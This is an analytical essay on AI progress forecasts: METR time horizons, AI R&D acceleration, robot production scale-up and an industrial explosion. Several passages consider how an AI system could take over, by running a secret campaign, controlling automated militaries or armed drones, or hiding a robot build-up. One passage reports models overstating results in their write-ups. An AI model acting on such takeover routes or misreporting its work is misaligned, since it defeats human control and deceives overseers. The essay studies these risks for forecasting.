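The chart plots each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. It measures difficulty, not how long the agent itself takes, which is usually several times less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

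1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent tries each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, which is shorter, is where it crosses 80%.

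A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have a much higher or lower chance of success on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) gives the figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

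| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours |

The last two figures are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR warns that any estimate above 16 hours from this set is unreliable.

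*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated from a broader index of AI ability that the best available models can do 30- to 40-hour tasks.

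### Turning the trend into a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a given length is:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

The doubling time depends on which years one counts. In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) put it at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000. Starting from 16 hours, a month-long task is log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings away, and a year-long task is log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7 doublings away. Counting from April 2026, the longest and shortest doubling times give these dates:

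| Target | Doubling every 89 days (2.9 months) | Doubling every 196 days (6.4 months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Month-long task | 10 months (February 2027) | 22 months (February 2028) |
| Year-long task | 20 months (December 2027) | 45 months (January 2030) |

The choice of doubling time shifts the projected date for year-long tasks by two years. Errors in the starting point matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because METR's estimates of human working times are rough. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by about three and a half months at the fast rate or eight months at the slow one. The same analysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% across the different ways it treated the human times.

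However, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, expected the fast pace to end in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts, and that share can't keep multiplying once it is large.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that, for AI, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute ones. So the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models covered much of that easier range in 2024, which may have made growth since then look faster than it was. But growth did not obviously slow afterwards. The horizon rose from about five hours for Claude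 Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 16 hours for Mythos Preview five months later.

Progress could also speed up. An agent that reliably noticed and fixed its own mistakes could work on tasks of almost any length, so beyond some point each doubling of task length might be easier than the last.

### How different is real work?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects that success half the time is a low bar. Requiring a higher success rate delays the dates but does not change the trend much. Mythos Preview's horizon is about four hours at 80% success, compared with 16 hours at 50%. That is two doublings fewer, so AI would be able to do the year-long task 6 months later at the fast rate, in June 2028, or 13 months later at the slow one, in early 2031.

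The nature of the tasks may matter more. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's tasks differ from real work in ways METR acknowledges. Software can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes severely. A takeover attempt would differ on all three counts, so even a year-long horizon on METR's tasks would not show that an AI system could run a secret campaign for a year.

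Companies have begun to publish data on their own use of AI, and the horizons in these data are far shorter than those the benchmarks imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculated from the data that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmarks imply 80% horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

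Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times as fast. An hour-long METR task might therefore count as six minutes of work inside a company. Some of the remaining factor of three or four may come from failures unrelated to the length of the task. If 15% of requests fail because the instructions are vague or a tool is broken, a model has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall (0.80 ÷ 0.85). Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for such failures, but nobody knows exactly how common they are.

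If we extrapolate from a horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026, AI is 12.9 doublings away from the year-long task. It would get there in December 2029 at the fast rate and September 2033 at the slow one. Both dates may be too early, since Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend.

METR's November update also found a weakness in models' judgement. Its researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, a routine part of METR's work, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

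### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every kind of mental work would also be better at designing machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up rapidly once AI does most AI research. A simple extrapolation does not account for this possibility, because it assumes that progress continues at about its past rate.

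Whether an explosion happens depends on two rates: how much each generation of AI speeds up research, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one generation takes 12 months to develop, and that each new generation does research twice as fast as the last. If the next improvement always needs 1.5 times as much research, each generation takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 75% as long as the one before:

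12 + 9 + 6.75 + 5.06 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months

In theory, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, so in practice progress would speed up until it hit some other limit. If each improvement needed three times as much research as the last, the generations would take 12, 18 and then 27 months, so progress would slow down even though AI was doing all the work.

In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra said that superintelligence that people could not control might arrive within a year after AI research is automated. AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, and copies of a model as good as those researchers would give them the equivalent of millions.

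The argument's main weakness is that researchers need computing power as well as ideas. To find out whether a new training method works, a company has to train models with it, which can occupy thousands of chips for days or weeks. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people use today would spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking (labour) can substitute for extra experiments (computing). If the two contribute equally and one can partly replace the other, economists might write the speed of progress as √(labour × computing). A hundred times as much labour with the same computing would then make progress √100 = 10 times as fast. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing and all the chips were already in use, a hundred times as much labour would add nothing.

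The same reasoning applies to coding. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. If coding takes half of researchers' time, output can at most double, even if AI writes all the code instantly. Kwa's colleagues disagree about how well such a model fits a real AI company.

AI researchers could get around some of these limits by writing code that uses chips more efficiently, or by finding small experiments that predict the results of large ones. But choosing the right experiment takes the sort of judgement that METR found lacking in November.

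### What has happened inside the companies

The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

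Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) traces the estimate to Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic's rate of improvement would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help, instead of doubling.

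METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training as the cause of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily determine the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

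In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model put themselves at about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company is roughly what one would expect if something other than labour, such as computing, were limiting the work. But METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

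Google DeepMind, by contrast, found that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one of its models scored above the trend, the company credited more computing and organisational investment.

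Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). He meant that AI is helping to build its successors, which could be true even if the overall rate of progress hasn't changed much. The interview is more recent, but an executive's remark is weaker evidence than an index the company has tracked over time.

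Tests in which AI works alone have gone worse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 7, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, so a company that relied on them would need people to check them. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

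The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier test that compared the costs of AI and human work. It used a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, which would pay humans for an improvement of about 4%. The best two models improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%. Those models are now several generations old, and humans had already found 78 improvements before they started.

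These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an assistant can make a researcher much faster without being able to do the research alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still contributes mainly by speeding up researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Doubling the speed of research once would halve the time to any later milestone. An explosion would require the speed to keep rising, and one year of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether it will.

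### Forecasts and their revisions

The most famous forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI overtakes the best human programmers in 2027, speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent within a year. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

The project's leaders treated that as one plausible story, and have since moved their own forecasts both later and earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist, defined as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Between the start of 2026 and April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

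These changes came partly from data and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend. He also cut the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Under the extrapolation formula, that change alone shortens the forecast by log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

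People still disagree about whether AI progress is ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that research doubled in speed several months earlier than in the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates, by more than a hundredfold, the length of real tasks that AI can do. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz is comparing the speed of research and Naam the reliability of AI at work.

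Two founders of DeepMind have also given dates. Demis Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human mental abilities, and has proposed a demanding test of whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Shane Legg provisionally estimates a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Minimal AGI is a lower bar that requires only the mental abilities people typically have.

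| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | October 2025 | AI better than top experts at any remote computer task | early 2030s |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2030 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | full range of human mental abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | typical human mental abilities | 65% before 2028 |

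The milestones differ so much that the dates are hard to compare. A system could meet Legg's standard and still be no use to a weapons designer. Most of these forecasters also lead AI companies or have built careers on the subject, and they rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among independent forecasters would.

### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra thinks vague definitions can double or triple a forecast, so she set out more exact ones in Planned Obsolescence. They depend on what would happen to a field if all the people, or all the AI systems, vanished from it:

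| Milestone | Test | Cotra's rough timing for AI research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | Without people, work continues at some pace above zero | within the next couple of years |
| Parity | Losing the AI systems would slow work more than losing the people | about two years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would speed work up | within a year of parity |

Suppose a company's research normally advances at a rate of 100. If the rate would fall to 5 without people and to 60 without AI, AI has reached adequacy but not parity. If it would fall to 70 without people and to 20 without AI, AI is past parity. AI reaches supremacy when the rate would rise above 100 without people, as in chess, where a human partner can only make the best programs play worse.

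Her timing, counted from 2026, puts parity in AI research around 2030 and supremacy around 2031. She thinks today's agents would probably get hopelessly stuck within weeks if they had to continue AI research alone, but tens of thousands of them might make some progress over several years. Nobody would find out, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it. In November, after reading METR's assessment, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold concerns speed, so a company could cross it while people were still essential to the research.

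The other three milestones are adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI production, which covers chips, the factories that make them, and power stations. Adequacy in production comes close to self-sufficient AI, and Cotra and Lee differ by decades on when self-sufficient AI will arrive. Cotra expects the systems that emerge from automated research to learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. After that, she thinks, the main task left is making enough machines for them to control. She thinks that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

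### Will people and organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They argue that its effects will arrive at the much slower pace of human and organisational change. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and on open-ended work. METR's judgement results support this view.

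Economic history gives their side some support. In the interview with Wiblin, Cotra summarised economists' argument that the richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for 100 to 150 years, and that neither electricity nor computers visibly changed that. People who expect faster change look further back. Growth in 3000 BC may have been about 0.1% a year, which doubles an economy in roughly 700 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. They think growth sped up because more people had more ideas, which allowed farms to feed still more people. AI could restart that loop if it did everything needed to make more AI. The ancient figures are guesswork, but both sides agree that growth rose sharply with the Industrial Revolution.

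In response to the slow-spread argument, Cotra says that AI companies can automate their own research first, without waiting for slower adopters such as hospitals. They have the money, the expertise and a strong commercial reason to do so. A model could help build its successor before its own release. Anthropic already uses unreleased models this way, and METR found that they accounted for much of the recent acceleration. If Cotra is right, slow adoption elsewhere would delay AI's benefits and its effect on jobs but do little to delay superintelligence.

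But managers at AI companies also have to decide what to trust. Google DeepMind has a strong incentive to automate its work, yet people were still involved in 88% of its code changes in October. Cotra would like companies to report the share of their code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed, with hardly any human involvement. She thinks that requiring people to approve everything limits how fast progress can go. A rapid rise in the share of such changes would show that companies were removing this limit, whatever was happening in the rest of the economy.

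## How fast could robots and factories be built?

Even if AI took over all the research at an AI company, factories would still have to build the robots it designed. A company can copy a model in minutes, but each robot needs motors, gears, a battery and time on an assembly line.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, asked how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They started with estimates of what the world made in 2025:

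| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

Industrial robots, which already do most of the world's automated factory work, are the slowest-growing group of robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that just over 600,000 were installed in 2025 and forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. At that pace, annual installations would take nine or ten years to double.

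### Can the humanoid trend last?

Small changes in the doubling time make an enormous difference. Starting from 16,000 humanoids in 2025, six years of growth would give:

- doubling every 6 months: 16,000 × 2^12 ≈ 65 million a year
- doubling every 9 months: 16,000 × 2^8 ≈ 4 million a year

Denain and Rivière extrapolate to "a world with" about 75 million humanoids in 2031. This is probably the total built by then rather than that year's output, because their figures for other robots only make sense as totals. If drone output doubled every 33 months, it would reach about 73 million a year in 2031, but the total ever built would be about 325 million, close to their figure of 312 million. The total for humanoids would be about 87 million if output doubled exactly every six months and 77 million if it doubled every 6.1 months, so rounding could explain why their figure is lower.

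Denain and Rivière consider this extrapolation very speculative. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. In addition, most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, since the robots can't yet do much useful work, and such demand won't support sales of tens of millions. They have more confidence in the trend for robot dogs, which customers buy for inspection and security. Chinese makers sell the simplest robot dogs for about $1,600 and have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%.

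The humanoid trend has nearly held so far in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint counted about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). It counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026), and more than 16,000 of those shipped in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of 6.8 months.

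Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates for the first half of the year that range from 19,100 to over 30,000, and the highest includes only Chinese makers. Those makers account for more than 97% of global shipments, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

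Few of these machines do factory work. Xataka, citing Counterpoint's figures, reports that a third of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment and another 27% into research and collecting training data. Only 12.8%, or about 2,800 robots, went into manufacturing. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that most of the growth since then has come from places such as theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses are still running trials. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026) reports that carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten. The surge in demand that Denain and Rivière set out to study has therefore not begun.

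### What happened in wartime

They estimated what such a surge could do by looking at wars that suddenly made governments want far more of a complicated product. The figures below show the factor by which output grew each year, so 2.8 means it nearly tripled.

| Product | Before the surge | During the surge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
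| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases most like robotics, the surge raised the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but the United States took four years to build that industry from almost nothing, even with huge sums of government money. Some products hardly need factories. Ukrainian drone production started in small workshops and grew to more than two million a year.

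Denain and Rivière then imagined that useful robots arrive at the end of 2027. By that time, they assume, humanoid production has slowed to doubling every nine months and has reached 200,000 a year. Doubling every nine months means multiplying by about 2.5 each year. With the wartime speed-up, three more years give:

- low: 200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million a year
- high: 200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million a year

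They round this to between 10 and 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Capable robots could be worth far more than any product in the table, so they would attract more money. But wartime governments could order whole industries to switch production, which a robot company can't do.

### Factories and gears

The first delay is building a factory. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but a company can convert an existing car factory in six to ten months.

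Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. These numbers are modest by the standards of the car industry, which makes around 90 million vehicles a year. A humanoid factory would probably make about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes vehicles, so if carmakers converted all their plants, they would have enough floor space to make tens of millions of humanoids a year.

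They would run out of parts first, in particular precision reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer is a set of gears that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers of several kinds. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, the kind used in joints such as the thigh, and each robot needs about six:

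3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The supply of cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, also limits production to 500,000 robots a year, because two million are made each year and each robot needs four. These limits assume that no other industry gets any reducers. If reducers became plentiful, shortages of torque sensors and of the encoders that measure a joint's position would limit production to about 1.25 million robots a year.

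Dexterous hands would worsen the shortage. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (the devices that move its joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think designs like that could triple the number of reducers per robot. Таралеж reports that Elon Musk has said nearly all of Optimus's components are new and have no supply chain yet. A robot with simple grippers would be easier to mass-produce but would leave more of the awkward repair work to people.

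Reducers are still much easier to make than computer chips. They need accuracy to thousandths of a millimetre, not millionths, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to grow at least fourfold by 2030 anyway, and think a surge in demand could raise it by 10 to 30 times. Allowing for both factories and parts, they give these annual rates for the end of 2030, three years after the surge begins:

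| | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near or beyond the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Robot dogs | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Market forecasts for 2030 are lower. The research firm IDC forecasts 750,000 humanoids, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış* (2026), and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. These lower figures would make sense if the forecasters are not counting on the sudden leap in what robots can do by the end of 2027 that Epoch's range depends on.

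Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole build-up. They leave out robots that help build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production, and they don't model a superintelligence directing the work.

### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, is about what happens without those assumptions. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. The essay describes three stages, but one won't necessarily lead to the next, because people could choose to stop.

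In the first stage, AI can do the thinking but robots are still clumsy, so AI directs human workers, like the ones with cameras and earpieces in Cotra's example. The essay estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive and companies three times as productive, for a sixfold increase, and the rest would come from more people doing physical work.

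These guesses rest on how much the best workers and companies already outdo the average. In studies of mostly manual jobs, the best one or two workers in a thousand produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Companies in roughly the top 2% produce 1.7 to 3.7 times as much as a typical one. But the best workers may owe part of their lead to strength and practice, which instructions through an earpiece can't supply, and the best companies often have better machines. Materials also limit output, since a factory that made ten times as many cars would need ten times as much steel.

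In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. The essay estimates that, with today's physical technology but unlimited AI labour to control it, the number could double in about a year. One calculation uses the value that US manufacturers add with their buildings and equipment. In 2022 they produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of such capital. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in:

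5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Better management by AI might then cut this by a factor of two to four. The essay's other calculation estimates how long a humanoid robot would have to work to pay for its own construction. The simplest version gives five months, and correcting for what it omits raises that to very roughly a year. The appendix's final estimate for the first real-world doubling times is longer, at "a few years".

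Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. The essay expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar energy. Three doublings would then roughly halve the cost (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With a million robots that at first double every year, and a growth rate that doubles after every three doublings:

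- after 3 years: 8 million robots
- 18 months later: 64 million
- 9 months later: 512 million
- 4½ months later: 4 billion

That takes less than six years. If the first doubling took three years instead of one, the same growth would take about 17 years.

Humanoid prices have so far fallen more slowly than this. Webtekno reports that shipments in the first half of 2026 were more than five times those of a year earlier, while the average price fell by 20%, from $37,000 to $29,600. That is about 9% per doubling of output, and at that rate the price would halve after seven or eight doublings. But one year of average prices is weak evidence, because the mix of cheap and expensive models changes.

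Some people who expect superintelligence guess that within about a year it could raise output to a billion humanoid robots a year. That would be 5,000 times the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027. The steepest wartime rise in their table was less than fivefold a year.

In the final stage, production moves to tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps like those Drexler proposed. The essay uses living things to estimate how fast these machines could multiply. Rat populations can double in about six weeks, fruit flies in days and some bacteria in hours. The essay puts the fastest plausible doubling time for machines that could rebuild a modern economy at days or weeks.

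Fruit flies show that something with a brain can multiply that quickly, but they eat food made by other organisms and can't build chip factories. The essay also notes that flies can't be programmed to follow instructions. To check whether robots would reach such speeds before they filled the Earth, it extends the cost trend over a billionfold increase in their number. The resulting doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the trend chosen. The last figure is absurd, so the method barely limits the possible answers.

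### Do robots build robots yet?

In September 2026, the Chinese company UBTech began production at a Liuzhou factory designed to make up to 10,000 humanoids a year and advertised as a place where "robots build robots", one every ten minutes (Kanchwala, 2026, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*). According to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, UBTech's wheeled robots load, sort and carry materials there. Human workers, robot arms and other specialised machines still do most of the precise assembly. The 10,000 robots a year are a design target that the factory has not yet reached. At one every ten minutes, making them would take about 1,670 hours, less than a year of eight-hour shifts. A plant that could hold that pace day and night would make about 50,000 a year.

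The factory fits Lee's expectation that specialised machines and people will keep working side by side. It is also an early case of robots doing some of the work of making robots, and their share of that work could grow.

### Materials, energy and wear

The essay argues that raw material shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or dug deeper. But those economies took decades to double. If robot production doubled every year, miners would have to double their output of each metal about once a year, and substitutes would have to arrive just as fast. A shortage might slow this growth for years without ending it.

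Energy supply should not limit the first few hundred million robots. If a humanoid used 500 watts on average (an assumed figure), a billion of them would use 500 gigawatts, roughly a seventh of the world's electricity. The mines and factories needed to build them would use more. Energy could also limit how fast production grows. A solar panel takes about a year to produce as much energy as was used to make it, so an economy that ran entirely on today's panels could hardly double every month.

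The ultimate limit is heat. The essay calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, or about 12,000 for every person alive, if each were as efficient as a human body. If industry produced significantly more energy than Earth receives from the sun, the planet would become too hot to live on, which is close to the largest cause of extinction in Greenblatt's estimate.

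Wear could do more to slow growth in the early years. Suppose that 1,000 robots can build another 1,000 in a year. If robots last two years on average, about 500 wear out that year, so the population grows by half and takes 1.7 years to double. If they last only one year, it doesn't grow. Motors that fail after a week, which Lee worries about, would therefore slow growth as well as raise repair bills. The US manufacturing figures behind the essay's estimate don't subtract wear. They also leave out the mines, railways and power lines that factories depend on, which a self-copying economy would have to copy too.

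### Permits and satellites

Regulation could slow the build-up in some countries. In the debate with Cotra, Lee pointed out that Waymo has working self-driving software but will still need years to replace most taxis, because it has to build factories and win approval city by city. According to Таралеж, Chinese regulators have already acted to slow stock market listings by humanoid makers, though this doesn't stop companies from building robots. Strict rules in Europe or the United States would do little to slow production while nearly all humanoids come from China. Governments that feared falling behind a rival might waive their rules, as they do in wartime.

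An AI system could hardly hide a build-up on this scale. Factories making ten million humanoids a year would cover about ten square kilometres, and orders for reducers would have to rise to 20 times current world production. But the AI wouldn't need to hide the build-up if governments and companies wanted the robots and paid for the factories.

### How many machines would be enough?

Cotra thinks that an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies to do its physical work if it were to be self-sufficient. She and Lee estimate that AI depends on tens of millions of people today. Manufacturers have made about 54,000 humanoid robots since the start of 2025, and most of them entertain people or collect data.

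At today's speeds, it would also take more than one robot to replace each worker. Epoch AI notes that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but can work 20 hours a day. Such a robot does between a quarter and five-sixths as much work in a day as a person on an eight-hour shift. Replacing 30 million workers would then take 36 million to 120 million robots, even if the robots could do every job.

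Epoch's surge could supply that many, but not by 2030. If factories made ten million humanoids in 2031 and doubled their output every year after that, they would have made 70 million by the end of 2033 and 150 million by the end of 2034, about seven years after the surge began. Seven years is only somewhat faster than the 10 to 20 years Lee allows between a working prototype and mass production. Much of his disagreement with Cotra is therefore about when the scale-up will start, since Lee thinks nobody is close to having the prototype.

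If an AI needed very few robots, reliability would matter less. Lee said that if a thousand humanoids were enough, the AI could use ones that broke down every week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them.

A takeover that left people alive to run the mines and power stations could require far fewer new machines, or none. Germany invaded the Netherlands with about 150,000 soldiers, and the world already makes more drones than that every four days. Most of those drones are not weapons, and drones can't occupy a town or arrest anyone. But production of armed drones can grow quickly, as it did in Ukraine's workshops. An AI system that controlled the armies already using armed drones would not have to wait for humanoid robots.

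## Could people or other AI systems stop it?

An AI system that tried to take over armies or factories would have to overcome the people who run them, so its power depends partly on how well others respond. Suppose a model could break into nine out of ten company networks today. If the companies used the same model to find and fix their weaknesses, it might break into only one in ten next year, even with the same skills.

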